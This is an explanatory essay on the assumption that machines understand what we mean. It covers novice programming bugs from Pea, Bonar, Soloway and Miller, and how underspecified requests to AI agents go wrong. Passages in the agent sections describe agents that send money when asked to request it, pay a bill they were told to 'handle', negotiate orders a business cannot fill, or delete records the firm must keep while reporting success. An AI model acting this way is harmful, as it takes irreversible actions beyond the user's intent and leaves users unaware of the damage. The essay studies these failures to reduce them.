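# The belief that machines understand what we mean, and the errors it causes in instructing AI

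## What a machine needs to be told

People instruct computers mainly by writing programs or by making requests to an AI system in ordinary language. Either way, they often leave out something the machine needs. One cause is the hidden-mind belief, the often unspoken assumption that the machine will work out what they mean. The name comes from research on beginners learning to program. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, called the belief a "superbug" and traced several kinds of error to it.

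The belief that machines understand what we mean is false of programming languages but partly true of current AI systems, which fill in much of what their users leave unsaid. This makes the remaining errors harder to predict, so it helps to know which failures come from the user and what reduces them.

The matter has become more pressing because AI agents, which use software tools to carry out requests, now send email and make purchases for millions of people. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's agent Muse between September 8 and October 21, 2026, and that shopping is its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to subscribers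 who pay $20 a month, when the cheapest plan with access had previously cost $100.

### Intent, instruction and execution

Suppose the manager of a small office types "clear out the old client files" to an AI agent. The manager knows several things that the request leaves out. The archive drive is nearly full, and the manager wants to free up space there. The working drive holds folders for current clients, and the manager wants those left alone. The firm must also keep every client record for seven years, which the manager would say at once if asked.

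The manager's *intent* is what the manager wants to happen, including any limits the manager would insist on if asked. The definition includes these limits because few people have every limit in mind while they type. The seven-year rule is therefore part of the intent even if the manager didn't think of it that morning. The *instruction* is what the manager tells the machine, and *execution* is what the machine then does.

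Errors can arise at each point. An intent may be unsettled, for example if the manager has never decided whether a client who left in the spring counts as old. It may also be mistaken. If video recordings take up most of the archive drive, deleting letters and invoices will free very little space, however well the manager words the request. An instruction goes wrong when it leaves out part of the intent or expresses it badly.

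An agent can carry out a clear instruction wrongly, for reasons that have little to do with how the user phrased it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to request $30 from a man named Daniel, and whose agent sends Daniel $30 instead. That agent picked the wrong tool, but an agent might also pick the right tool and fill in the wrong details, such as another person's account.

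Another of their examples is harder to classify. A user tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment, and the agent pays. It could also have handled the request by rejecting it or by telling the user it had arrived. The agent chose an interpretation that the user hadn't specified but hadn't ruled out.

### What an instruction can leave open

An instruction is *underspecified* when it fits several courses of action and the user would reject at least one of them. A machine could follow the manager's six-word instruction by deleting everything on the archive drive that is more than five years old, which would destroy records the firm has to keep.

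She and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a request is underspecified unless it and its context together single out one intended sequence of actions. Taken literally, this would make almost every instruction underspecified, because people don't specify or care about details such as the order in which files are deleted. Whether the user would object is a more useful test. But the researchers are right to include context. If the agent's documents include the firm's policy on keeping records, the same six-word request no longer leaves the seven-year rule unspecified.

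A gap in an instruction is either *missing* information, where the instruction omits a point that matters, or *ambiguous* information, where people could read the wording in more than one way. The manager's request doesn't mention a drive, so that information is missing. "Old client files" is ambiguous because it could mean old files about clients or the files of former clients, and "old" could mean two years or twenty. Ambiguous wording does no harm if the context settles what to do. For example, if every file on the drive were a letter from the 1990s to a former client, either reading would lead to the same deletions.

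It also helps to sort gaps by what the absent information was for. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a set of 48 test tasks for AI agents, distinguish three roles:

- The goal is the final state or product the user wants.
- The context is what the agent has to know to get there, such as which files or sources to use.
- A *constraint* is a limit on how the agent may reach the goal: what it must not touch, spend or open, and whose approval it needs.

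They wrote one complete version of every task and six deficient ones, each with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of one task, the goal is a precise count of the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it is a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file without indicating what to produce. In their runs, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. Other classifications differ a little. *LHAW* (2026), which based its categories on where agents failed in 33 tasks, lists inputs separately from context.

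Sorted this way, the office request looks as follows.

| | What the manager intends | What the six words contain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Free space on the archive drive by deleting files the firm no longer needs | "Clear out", which might mean delete, compress or move elsewhere (ambiguous) |
| Context | The files are on the archive drive | Nothing about drives (missing) |
| Constraint | Keep every record less than seven years old | Nothing about keeping records (missing) |

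People easily leave a constraint out of an instruction because the instruction sounds complete without it. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (2026), Mikhail Voloshin, whose company sells AI-integration services, describes a hypothetical small jewelry maker that asks an agent to "increase visibility" without adding "but promise only what we can make". The agent negotiates orders from large retailers that the business could never fill.

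People can make such omissions with each other because they have *common ground*, the things that both know and know they share. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals described a project once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They left out of the colleague's version details that an expert would know or could find out, because they assumed that anyone hired for the project would have that expertise.

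Suppose the office manager gives the six words to a new human assistant who has never heard of the seven-year rule. The assistant probably still knows that firms have to keep some records for some time, that erasing a client's file is serious, and that the manager would rather answer a question than lose a contract. A sensible assistant checks which of the two drives is full and asks how far back to go. Another might guess, especially if asking feels like admitting ignorance. Even then, a person working through folders by hand is slow, so somebody may notice the mistake before it does much damage.

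### Programs, language models and agents

A programming language gives each valid statement one meaning, with some exceptions. For example, the C standard leaves the results of certain operations undefined. Who wrote a statement, and why, doesn't affect what the computer does with it.

Before a script, which is a short program, can do the office job, somebody has to replace "client files" with the address of a folder and "old" with a number, because the programming language has no statement for either phrase. The script might then delete every file in the archive drive's client folder that nobody has changed in five years, including records last changed six years ago. It will do the same to an identical drive every time.

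Having to be precise helped the manager only up to a point. Writing the script forced decisions about the drive and the cutoff, but not about the firm's duty to keep records, because the program runs without that decision. The computer also doesn't catch every bad decision. A mistyped folder name will normally produce an error message, but if the script names the wrong folder and that folder exists, the program will delete files from it.

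Unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that someone wrote out, a *language model* gets its behavior mostly from training on a very large body of text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The context is everything the model receives at that moment, including the user's words, earlier messages and perhaps some documents. The output is a likely continuation of the context. Given the manager's six words, the model produces a response suited to what people usually mean by such a phrase.

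Interpreting a request by its most common meaning usually works, because most people intend that meaning. The method is weakest on facts specific to one user. A current model may well mention the need to keep business records, since so much writing about office files does, but it has to get from the context which rule binds the user's firm and which drive is full. Systems also commonly choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same request can be interpreted differently on different days.

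When a model that only produces text misinterprets an instruction, the manager loses little more than the time spent reading the output. An *agent*, however, acts on its interpretation. In the usual cycle, as She and colleagues describe it, the model chooses a tool and fills in its settings, the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question or finishes. A *clarifying question* is one the model asks before acting, to settle what the user meant.

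The software that runs this cycle is the *harness*. It gives the model tools, permissions and ways to reach the user. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts, all of which affect what happens to the office files. The first is the loop itself. The second is the interface to the tools, which determines whether the agent can reach both drives and whether "delete" moves files to a recoverable bin or erases them permanently. The third is context management, which determines whether the firm's records policy is in the model's context when it selects files. The fourth is a set of control mechanisms, such as a rule that holds any large deletion until the manager confirms it. OpenAI's Dots have a similar control for spending, which lets subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its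 always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Because their harnesses can differ, two agents built on the same model can respond quite differently to the same six-word instruction.

In one possible run, the harness passes the request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model calls a tool to list the drives, and the listing shows a folder named "Clients" on each. It calls another tool to sort the files by date. The context gives no cutoff, so the model picks a plausible one, five years, and calls the deletion tool. The agent then correctly reports how much space it has freed.

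If the model had happened to take "old" to mean ten years and kept to the archive drive, the same agent would have done no harm and obeyed the seven-year rule without any information about it. With a better harness or a more cautious model, the agent might have found the policy document or asked the manager for a date. The manager, who sees only the request and a favorable report, may not be able to tell these cases apart. Anyone can check the five-year cutoff in the text of the script, but the agent's cutoff appears only in a tool call that the manager may never look at.

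The agent could do damage in two ways, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, scores separately. Emptying the client folder on the working drive would be a "wrong target" error. Deleting six-year-old records from the archive drive would be an "over-scope" error, because the agent would be in the right place but delete more than the user allowed. Naming the drive would guard against the first error but not the second.

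Some agents also act without a new request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that Dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a Dot finds a lower price on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The only instruction in a case like that may be a general permission given some time ago, and the agent has to infer the rest of the user's intent from whatever it has on record about them.

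Huang and colleagues judge the agent's work on every version of a task against the complete version, including requirements the agent never received. They score whether the agent completed the task separately from whether it obeyed the constraints. By that standard, the agent that deleted the six-year-old records from the archive drive completed its task but broke a constraint. The score does not show whether it is fair to blame the agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it.

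## The hidden mind in novice programmers' errors

Beginners' programs are useful for studying the hidden-mind belief on its own, because a programming language, unlike an AI agent, does not fill gaps by guessing what the user meant.

Pea argued that students from primary school to college make certain errors whichever programming language they are learning. He called the faulty ideas behind these errors conceptual *bugs* and sorted them into three classes: parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism.

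### Three classes of error

A student with a parallelism bug assumes that several lines of a program can be active at the same time. One of Pea's test programs looked roughly like the one below. *Size* is a variable, a name for a stored value that the program can change.

```
if Size = 10 then print "Hello"
for Size = 1 to 10
    print Size
```

The computer runs the first line once. Size is not 10 yet (in BASIC, for example, an unset variable starts at zero), so the computer prints nothing and moves on. The loop then sets Size to each number from 1 to 10 in turn and prints it. Size does reach 10, but only after the computer has run the line that tests for it. The output is the numbers from 1 to 10 and no greeting.

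*Why Is programming an unnatural activity?* (Thomas, 2012), a mailing-list summary of Pea's work, reports that 8 of 15 high-school students in the second year of a programming course predicted a "Hello" after the 10. The eight expected the first line to keep checking while the loop ran, as a person would. Someone at a shop door who hears "if we get to ten customers, say hello" and then starts counting will say hello at ten.

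These students were probably the class that Kurland, Pea and colleagues followed for a year in *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (1986), since that class also had 15 second-year students. If so, they made the error despite a good deal of teaching. The class met for forty minutes every school day, with a teacher the researchers thought excellent, and studied six languages. The researchers put a similar trap into the tests for four of the languages: a line that would print something if a condition held, placed where the condition could never hold when the computer reached it. Few students could work out what these programs would print. Many understood single lines, but they "seemed to evaluate these lines out of context".

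In an intentionality bug, the student treats the program as if it had goals and could see what was going to happen elsewhere in itself. Here is an invented example, a game that takes away two lives per round:

```
Lives = 3
repeat
    print "Play"
    Lives = Lives - 2
until Lives = 0
print "Game over"
```

A student who sees that the game should end when the player runs out of lives may predict two rounds and then "Game over". After each round, the computer checks whether Lives equals 0. Lives is 1 after the first round and −1 after the second, so it skips 0, and the program keeps printing "Play" and never reaches its last line. A parallelism bug would not explain the student's prediction, because Lives would never be 0 even if the computer checked it constantly. The student has read the condition as "until no lives are left", which is what the programmer meant, and expects the program to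 act on that.

Egocentrism bugs appear mostly when students write programs. The student assumes that the code holds more of their meaning than they have put into it. Pea's example came from an interview that Jeffrey Bonar and Elliot Soloway published in 1983, with a student who had to write a program that reads ten whole numbers and prints their average. *Expanding Models of Cognition within Computing Education Research* (2016), a draft conference paper that disputes Pea's interpretation, reproduces her plan. Without its comments and line numbers, it runs roughly as follows:

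```
repeat
    read Num
    Count := Count + 1
    Sum := Sum + Num
until Count := 10
Average := Sum div Num
print Average
```

In Pascal, := stores the value on its right under the name on its left, and "div" divides and drops any remainder. The interviewer asked whether the Count line and the Sum line were the same kind of statement. In Pascal they are, because both add two values and store the result. The student said they were different. She described the Count line as "something that keeps the loop under control" and said the Sum line stored information to take out of the loop. Pea counted this as egocentrism because the student credited the language with knowing what each line was for.

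*Expanding Models of Cognition within Computing Education Research* replies that the question was vague. The two lines play different roles for the programmer, and the student may have been talking about those roles. The objection is fair, because she never said that Pascal could tell the lines apart, and Bonar and Soloway themselves suggested that programming languages should let people record such roles.

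Her plan contains a better candidate for an egocentrism bug, in a line that neither side of the dispute discusses. To get the average, she divides Sum by Num, which at that point holds the last number read. Suppose the ten numbers add up to 60 and the last is 2. The average is 6, but this program prints 30. She also told the interviewer that the count starts at zero, though none of the lines shown sets it to zero. A person who knew the program was meant to average ten numbers would start from zero and divide by ten without being told. Still, she was writing a plan, not finished code, so she may have left some steps out on purpose.

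### Whether the errors share a root

Pea traced all three classes of error to the superbug, the assumption of a hidden mind. This one assumption could produce all three, because a mind that had read the whole program would remember the greeting when Size got to 10, end the game when the lives ran out, and know that the average of ten numbers is their sum divided by ten. This also explains why the errors don't depend on the programming language, since a student could bring the same assumption to any language.

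But each class of error has rival explanations. A student who expects an "if" statement to keep checking its condition might be thinking of a smoke alarm, which checks continuously and has no mind. In everyday English, "if" often introduces a standing instruction, and Bonar and Soloway traced many beginners' errors to habits from ordinary language. Thomas also summarizes work by Mitchel Resnick, who built a version of the children's programming language Logo in which several agents act at once. Resnick argued that programs which run one step at a time are a poor match for the world children know, because people, animals and objects act in parallel. His students easily grasped the idea of agents that send each other messages, but they still made errors about timing. Some expected actions to happen in turn when they happened together, and others expected the reverse.

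Spohrer and Soloway raised a broader objection in the 1980s. They examined the bugs in novices' programs to test a common belief among teachers that most bugs come from misconceptions about language constructs, such as loops and conditionals. They concluded that these misconceptions were less widespread and less troublesome than people thought, and that many bugs arose because students had difficulty putting the pieces of a program together. The averaging plan fits this description quite well. Its author has a sensible method for keeping a running total and knows that an average requires a division, but she joins the two with the wrong variable.

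This is only partial evidence against the superbug, because the superbug is an idea about the machine, and a student could hold it while knowing the definition of every construct. Spohrer and Soloway themselves listed a "human-interpreter problem" among the causes of bugs, in which the student assumes that the computer interprets the code as the student does. Their work does raise the question of how many bugs the superbug explains. Pea's examples show that such errors happen, but not what share of all errors they make up.

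It is also hard to judge what students believe from the bugs in their programs. In the early 1980s Bayman and Mayer taught BASIC to 30 undergraduates with a self-paced manual and an Apple II computer, and then asked them what happens inside the machine when it carries out each of nine statements. They report in *A diagnosis of beginning programmers’ misconceptions of BASIC programming statements* that the students did adequately on tests of writing programs but had a wide range of misconceptions about the statements. A student who thinks that the computer keeps checking an "if" condition as the program runs can write working programs for months, as long as the "if" comes after the loop. So misconceptions could be common even if they cause few of the bugs that researchers count.

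The rival explanation that I would expect to account for most omissions needs no idea about computers at all.

People may simply overlook gaps in instructions, no matter who will follow them. Kurland and colleagues gave students driving directions written for another person and asked them to find and correct the faults. In four places the directions lacked information the driver would need. The second-year programmers noticed 1.67 of these gaps on average, and students who had stopped after one year of programming noticed 2.00. The difference was not statistically significant, and students who had never programmed did about as well.

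The directions were for a human driver, so a false belief about machines can't explain why students missed these gaps. The researchers thought the students had trouble with *decentering*, which means separating what one knows from what is on the page. Among the 15 programmers, those who did better on the driving directions also tended to do better on the programming tests (the correlation was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match). This suggests that the two tasks draw on a common skill, though the figure is rough with so few students. The students were also checking somebody else's directions, which may be easier or harder than noticing what is missing from one's own.

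An omission in a program is therefore weak evidence of the hidden-mind belief. The student may have expected the computer to fill the gap, or may not have noticed it.

### What kind of belief it is

Few students would say, if asked, that Pascal knows what they are trying to do, so if they write programs as though it did, it is unclear in what sense they believe it. The abstract of Pea's article calls the superbug a "default strategy". Another abstract of Pea's work, in an education database, calls it an "intuitive feeling" that programming languages have humanlike interpretive powers. Students might be able to report such a feeling, while a strategy shows in what they do.

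There are at least three ways to understand the belief:

- It is a stated belief. The student thinks the computer can work out the purpose of a program and would say so.
- It is a default strategy borrowed from conversation. The student would deny that the computer understands, but writes for it as one writes for a person, having had years of practice at that and very little at anything else.
- It is a lapse of attention. The student knows how the computer will run the program and forgot something.

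The averaging plan shows how these three explanations differ. If the novice who wrote it held a stated belief, she would defend dividing by Num by saying that the computer knows she wants an average. If she was using a conversational default, she would make no such claim, but she might reread the line several times and see nothing wrong, because to her "Num" means how many numbers there are. If her attention had lapsed, she would probably find the mistake as soon as somebody asked her to check the line.

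| | Does the computer know what the program is for? | On checking the faulty line | In later programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | "Yes" | Defends it | Makes the same error until someone corrects the belief |
| Conversational default | "No" | Often misses the fault, but finds it by working through the values step by step | Makes the same error where the purpose seems obvious |
| Lapse of attention | "No" | Finds the fault | Makes scattered errors |

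Asking the same students all three things would separate these possibilities better than counting errors does. The existing evidence is indirect.

Inattention is a poor explanation for the "Hello" predictions. More than half of the class gave the same wrong answer, whereas lapses would normally produce a variety of wrong answers, although a misleading question can lead many inattentive people to the same one. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students’ Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) concludes from earlier research that slips are common but easier to fix, and that misunderstandings about how programs run account for most of the errors students make repeatedly. It cites Spohrer and Soloway, among others, but their conclusion about constructs fits this claim only if "how programs run" covers more than the meaning of single statements.

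Lapses of attention are a more plausible explanation for egocentrism bugs. Thomas remarks that these bugs turn up all the time in his own code and in that of other experienced programmers, who know that a computer can't guess what they meant. But this also fits a default habit of treating the computer like a conversational partner, which returns whenever a programmer stops paying attention. The two explanations are compatible, since attention may normally suppress that habit.

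The interview about the averaging plan offers little evidence of a stated belief. The student made no claim about what Pascal knows, and Pea inferred what she believed from how she distinguished two lines.

The case for a conversational default rests on errors that would be good practice in conversation. *Qualifying Novices' Conceptual Resources in Computer Science I* (Aldana Lira, 2024) describes Craig Miller and Amber Settle's finding that beginners often refer to a property of an object, such as its name, where the program needs the object itself. People regularly do this with each other, and listeners understand that someone who says "I'm reading Austen" means one of her books.

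According to Aldana Lira, Josie Taylor argued in 1990 that conversational habits can act as "superstrategies" as well as "superbugs" in programming. They help when a student works out in ordinary language what a program should do and then translates that into code, but they do harm when they bring in assumptions the student doesn't notice, such as that the computer can run lines out of order.

Tenenberg and Ben-David Kolikant point out in *Computer Programs, Dialogicality, and Intentionality* that a program addresses both the computer, which follows the formal rules of the language, and people, who try to see how the program will work in a real setting. A variable name like "Average" is there for the people, since the computer would do the same with a variable called "Banana". A beginner who expects well-chosen names to change the result has confused the two audiences, but is right that names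 carry meaning for human readers.

### Fixed ideas or improvised ones

Pea described the bugs as persistent, which suggests that students carry them from one program to the next. Other researchers doubt that novices' ideas are so stable. *Expanding Models of Cognition within Computing Education Research* argues, following earlier work in science education, that a student who seems to have a stored misconception may have put the idea together on the spot to answer the question.

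The paper supports this with the varied meanings of the plus sign. In the language C, adding 1 to a variable increases a count. In JavaScript, adding "ly" to a word makes a longer word, and in a graphics package for the language R, a plus sign adds a layer of points to a chart. An expert has to switch between these meanings depending on the context. The paper therefore favors judging ideas by how useful they are for a particular piece of code, instead of sorting them into right and wrong.

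Some evidence suggests that novices' ideas do shift. Aldana Lira interviewed six beginners as they worked on programming problems and found that they had several different ideas of what it means to assign a value to a variable. The thesis also reviews earlier studies. In one, by Chao and colleagues, students more often formed a correct picture of *recursion*, in which a program calls itself, when the task gave them more contextual support. In another, students translated English sentences into logical formulas, and Herman and colleagues traced their errors to differences between the tasks rather than to misunderstandings.

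If this view is right, the eight students who expected a "Hello" need not have believed beforehand that an "if" line keeps checking its condition. They may have been making sense of an unfamiliar arrangement of lines as best they could. A single question can't distinguish these possibilities. Nor can the test scores that Kurland and colleagues collected, although correlations between the students' results in BASIC, COBOL, FORTRAN and Logo ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. The same students tended to struggle in every language, but they could have done so for different reasons each time. Stronger evidence for a persistent bug would be a student who made the same wrong prediction about several programs that looked different but contained the same trap.

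A default strategy fits this evidence better than a fixed belief does, since people fall back on a default when nothing in the situation suggests a better method. But this explanation predicts less, because almost any pattern of errors would be consistent with it unless it specifies when people use the default. Teachers need to correct a fixed false belief only once, but to counter a default they need to teach another method that students will think of at the right moment. This is one purpose of teaching with a notional machine, a simplified account of how the computer carries out a program.

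### Politeness, feeling understood and reading purpose into machines

Three well-known lines of research describe reactions to computers that resemble the hidden-mind belief but are different from it.

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave it higher ratings when they answered on that computer than on another computer or on paper, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. Nass and Moon argued that the participants followed social habits without thinking, and rejected the explanation that they thought of computers as human.

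This makes a conversational default more credible, because it shows that people can treat a machine socially while denying that it deserves such treatment. But being polite to a machine is different from believing that it will work out what you mean, which is the hidden-mind belief. A programmer can swear at a computer and still expect it to know what "Num" means, or thank it and still specify every step.

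Users of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, felt that it understood them. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed, changing words such as "my" to "your", and fitting the result into a ready-made reply. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

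Users could feel understood by ELIZA, and nothing they left unsaid could lead to a wrong result, because it carried out no task for them. But a programmer who relies on the computer to understand what they mean discovers the mistake when the program runs. The students in Kurland and colleagues' study had to write a simple version of ELIZA as their final Logo project, which is a good way to learn how little understanding such replies require.

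In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman studied how people interpret a machine's responses by filming pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerized help system. The system could register only actions that changed the copier's state, such as pressing a button, and it selected its next instruction based on them. The users talked to each other and tried things out, and they took each new display as a reply to whatever they had just done. When the display returned to an earlier instruction, they could not always tell whether they should repeat the step for the next page or had done it wrong the first time.

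Suchman's users read purpose into what the machine showed them, while Pea's students expected the machine to work out the purpose of what they wrote. The first assumption can lead to the second, because a user who thinks a display shows that the machine has understood so far has some reason to leave the next point unsaid.

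## What people leave out when they write instructions in ordinary language

If beginners write programs the way they talk to people, the same gaps should appear in instructions that people write for each other. Researchers have looked for these gaps by asking people who can't program to write a procedure in their own words.

### Instructions for a new clerk

Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students who were unfamiliar with computers to imagine they were clerks in a personnel office. Each student had a description of three files. The salary file listed every employee's hourly wage, hours worked and deductions for savings bonds. The personal file listed employee numbers, ages and marital status. Both were alphabetical by name. The job file, which listed job titles, hiring dates and performance ratings, was ordered by employee number and contained no names.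 To find somebody's job title, a clerk first had to look up the person's number in the personal file.

The students wrote instructions for six jobs that a manager might request. Miller told them to write for someone like themselves, such as a new clerk they were training, and stressed that the instructions had to be detailed. Almost all were reluctant, because they thought the jobs were straightforward and needed little explanation. They began typing very soon after seeing each problem and changed almost nothing afterwards.

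Miller then counted the necessary actions that the students had left out.

| Job | Actions omitted by all 14 students together |
|---|---|
| List the photographers with a superior rating | 1 |
| List people over 50 who earn more than $8 an hour | 1 |
| List people aged 64 or more with at least 20 years' experience | 13 |
| List technicians earning $6 an hour or more, and unmarried people earning less than $6 | 54 |
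| List everyone's wages for the last pay period | 17 |
| Enter a new employee in the files | 16 |

The fourth job, which needed all three files, accounts for more than half of the omissions, or nearly four per student. The steps students most often left out included those for getting between the salary file and the job file. In the wages job, they mostly left out finding a figure such as the hourly wage, or multiplying it by the hours worked. Miller thought the students saw working out someone's pay as a single action and were unwilling to break it up, or careless about doing so.

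A new clerk could probably fill most of these gaps. Anyone who takes a list of names to the job file will see that the file contains only numbers, and most people know how hourly pay works. The savings bonds might cause more trouble, because the manager asked for the wages that people "should receive", which could mean before or after the deductions.

Even the steps that students did write down often made sense only in context. Miller examined the students' references to files, records, items and newly made lists, and found that 42% depended on information outside their own step. For 18%, the previous step was enough, as when "this list" means the list the reader has just made. The other 24% depended on a step further back, the manager's request or other information. Students also tended to give a value without naming what it measured, such as writing "over 50" and leaving the reader to infer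 that this was an age.

The students seldom mentioned repeating a step, and none of them wrote a condition with an "otherwise". To check informally whether this would confuse anyone, Miller gave two lines from one student's instructions to about two dozen people with no programming training. The first line was to "see if the age of the person is greater than 50", and the second was to write the person's name on a list. Miller asked what they would do if the person was not over 50. Almost everyone answered, "Of course, you just check the next person". When Miller asked whether the two lines implied this, people typically replied that one would always do that in that situation.

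A computer that followed the two lines literally would compare one person's age with 50, write down that person's name whatever the result, and stop. Nothing in the wording makes the second line depend on the first or sends the computer on to the next record. The readers supplied both connections from experience. Miller pointed out that shampoo labels rely on it too, since a bather who followed "rinse, and repeat" literally would never stop.

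Miller concluded that programming computers in ordinary language faced three obstacles: style, semantics and world knowledge. The shampoo label and the missing "otherwise" illustrate the problem of world knowledge.

Miller used "style" to mean mainly the order in which people present things. A program usually sets out its loops and conditions first and puts the main action deep inside them, while people start with the main action and add the conditions afterwards. Miller made up an example about packing Christmas decorations, which takes about twenty lines as a program and four sentences in ordinary language. The first sentence is about packing large red decorations twelve to a box, and the last is about packing only the unbroken ones. A person would read all four before starting, but a machine that carried out each sentence as it reached it would pack broken decorations before reaching the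 rule against it.

The semantic obstacle is that a word's meaning depends on the words around it. In Miller's problems, for example, "make" has different meanings in "make a list" and "employees who make more than 8 dollars".

Miller thought these obstacles would rule out an unrestricted ordinary-language interface for a number of years. Language models have since overcome much of each of the three.

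### Rules for Pac-Man

Miller's students wrote for a person, but John Pane, Chotirat Ratanamahatana and Brad Myers found similar habits in instructions for a computer in *Studying the language and structure in non-programmers' solutions to programming problems* (2001). They showed fifth-graders situations from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, and asked the children to write down how the computer should make the game behave. In a second study, adults and children described how to carry out tasks on tables of data.

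Just over half of the children's statements about Pac-Man were rules that began with an event or condition, such as Pac-Man touching a ghost. When something had to happen repeatedly, the children left the repetition implicit about three-quarters of the time. When an action applied to several objects, they almost always described it for the whole group, as Miller's students also preferred to do. For situations with exceptions, they most often wrote a separate rule for each case. In about a quarter of them, they gave a general rule first and the exception afterwards, much as the rule about broken decorations comes last in Miller's example. In the data tasks, people who put a new item into the middle of a list usually didn't mention making room for it.

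Whether these instructions are incomplete depends on the programming language. "When Pac-Man hits a wall, he stops" works only if something keeps checking for walls. Some languages are built around rules like this, and the system does the checking, but in a language such as Pascal the programmer normally has to write a loop to do it. A child's rule can therefore be complete in one language and lack an essential step in another, even if the child believes the same things about both machines.

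### How an everyday procedure becomes a bug

Bonar, in *Natural Problem Solving Strategies and Programming Language Constructs*, followed these habits into students' programs. One exercise had nothing to do with programming. It asked for instructions for a junior clerk who sits outside a factory on payday and may look at the workers' checks. The clerk has to work out the average pay of everyone who comes out before the supervisor does. A typical answer went roughly like this:

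1. Identify a worker and check the wages.
2. Write them down.
3. Wait for the next worker, do the same, "and so on".
4. Stop when the supervisor comes out.
5. Count the workers.
6. Add up the wages.
7. Divide the total by the number of workers.

"And so on" stands for a loop. The writer describes the first round and leaves the clerk to work out which steps to repeat. The stopping rule appears after the loop, but the clerk has to keep it in mind from the beginning, since the supervisor could come out at any time. Bonar called this kind of rule a "demon", meaning a condition that has to be watched constantly. If the supervisor comes out first, there are no wages to average. The instructions don't cover this, but a clerk would report that nobody had come out before the supervisor.

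Bonar then considered a Pascal exercise with the same structure. The program has to read whole numbers until it reaches 99999 and then print the average of the numbers before it, so 99999 plays the part of the supervisor. In the everyday version, the clerk gets a value and then deals with it. A student who keeps to that order might write this loop, in which New is the latest number and all three variables start at zero:

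```
while New <> 99999 do
begin
    Read(New);
    Count := Count + 1;
    Total := Total + New
end
```

The sign <> means "is not equal to". Pascal checks the condition only at the start of each round. If the user types 5, 7 and 99999, the program counts 99999 as a third number and adds it to the total before checking again, so the average comes out as 33,337. If "while" worked like a demon, the loop would stop as soon as 99999 arrived, and the program would give the average of 5 and 7, which is 6.

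Experienced programmers avoid this by reading the first number before the loop starts. In each round, they process the current number and then read the next one. Bonar interviewed a student who got stuck on this arrangement. The student had put a "Read" above the loop and another at the bottom, but could see no use for the second ("It's not going to do anything for me") and crossed it out. The student then wondered how to get back to the first one. Without the second "Read", the program never gets another number, so if the first is 5, it keeps counting and adding fives forever.

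In *Preprogramming Knowledge* (1985), Bonar and Soloway give a general explanation of such bugs. A learner reaches an impasse, a point where they don't know enough of the programming language to decide what to write next. As a repair, they take the familiar way of giving the same instruction to a person and translate it into the programming language, often using a word the two share, such as "while". The resulting program may be valid, but it does something different from what a person would do if given the everyday instruction. The bug is predictable because people tend to describe everyday procedures in similar ways. Spohrer later used the same idea of impasse and repair in a model of how students write programs.

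An explanation like this could easily be made to fit any bug after the fact, but Soloway, Bonar and Kate Ehrlich tested one of its consequences. If students have trouble because Pascal's order differs from the everyday order, a language that allows the everyday order should reduce the trouble. They gave students a new kind of Pascal loop that let them get a value first and then process it. Beginners and intermediate students did significantly better on the averaging exercise. The new loop was no better than the old one at working out what a student meant, so at least some of the students' difficulty came from the order of the steps.

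The belief that "while" works like a demon is closer to a false idea about the machine. Bonar cites a study by Soloway and colleagues in which roughly a third of an introductory class held this belief. One student told Bonar's interviewer that the machine would need to check the value every time it changed. But a machine can do that without a mind, as a smoke alarm does. The student also called the answer a "total guess", which suggests an idea formed during the interview more than a settled belief.

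Bonar concluded that novices use natural language "even when they think they are using a programming language". This claim is narrower than the superbug Pea proposed, because it concerns the procedures people know how to write and doesn't address what they think will read those procedures.

### Whether people say more to a reader who knows less

Miller's students could safely leave out a lot because they were writing for people like themselves. To find out whether people adjust to a less capable reader, researchers have to vary the reader while keeping the task the same.

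In *What Non-Programmers Know about Programming* (1985), Galotti and Ganong also studied procedures written by people who couldn't program. According to a later summary by Pane and Myers, the instructions became more precise when the researchers made sure the writers understood how limited the recipient's intelligence was. This suggests that people like Miller's students could have written fuller instructions, but left some steps out because they saw no need for them.

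It doesn't show what people assume about a machine when nobody warns them. People would improve after being corrected whether they had expected the reader to work everything out or hadn't thought about the reader at all.

Onorato and Schvaneveldt (1987), in *Programmer-nonprogrammer differences in specifying procedures to people and computers*, compared how programmers and nonprogrammers write instructions for people and for computers. If programmers give a computer more detail than they give a person, and nonprogrammers give both the same amount, people probably have to learn to write for a machine. This pattern would not show that nonprogrammers think the computer has a mind, because they may just not know what it needs. A writer who explains a step to a stranger with no relevant background but leaves it out for a computer would be better evidence of that belief.

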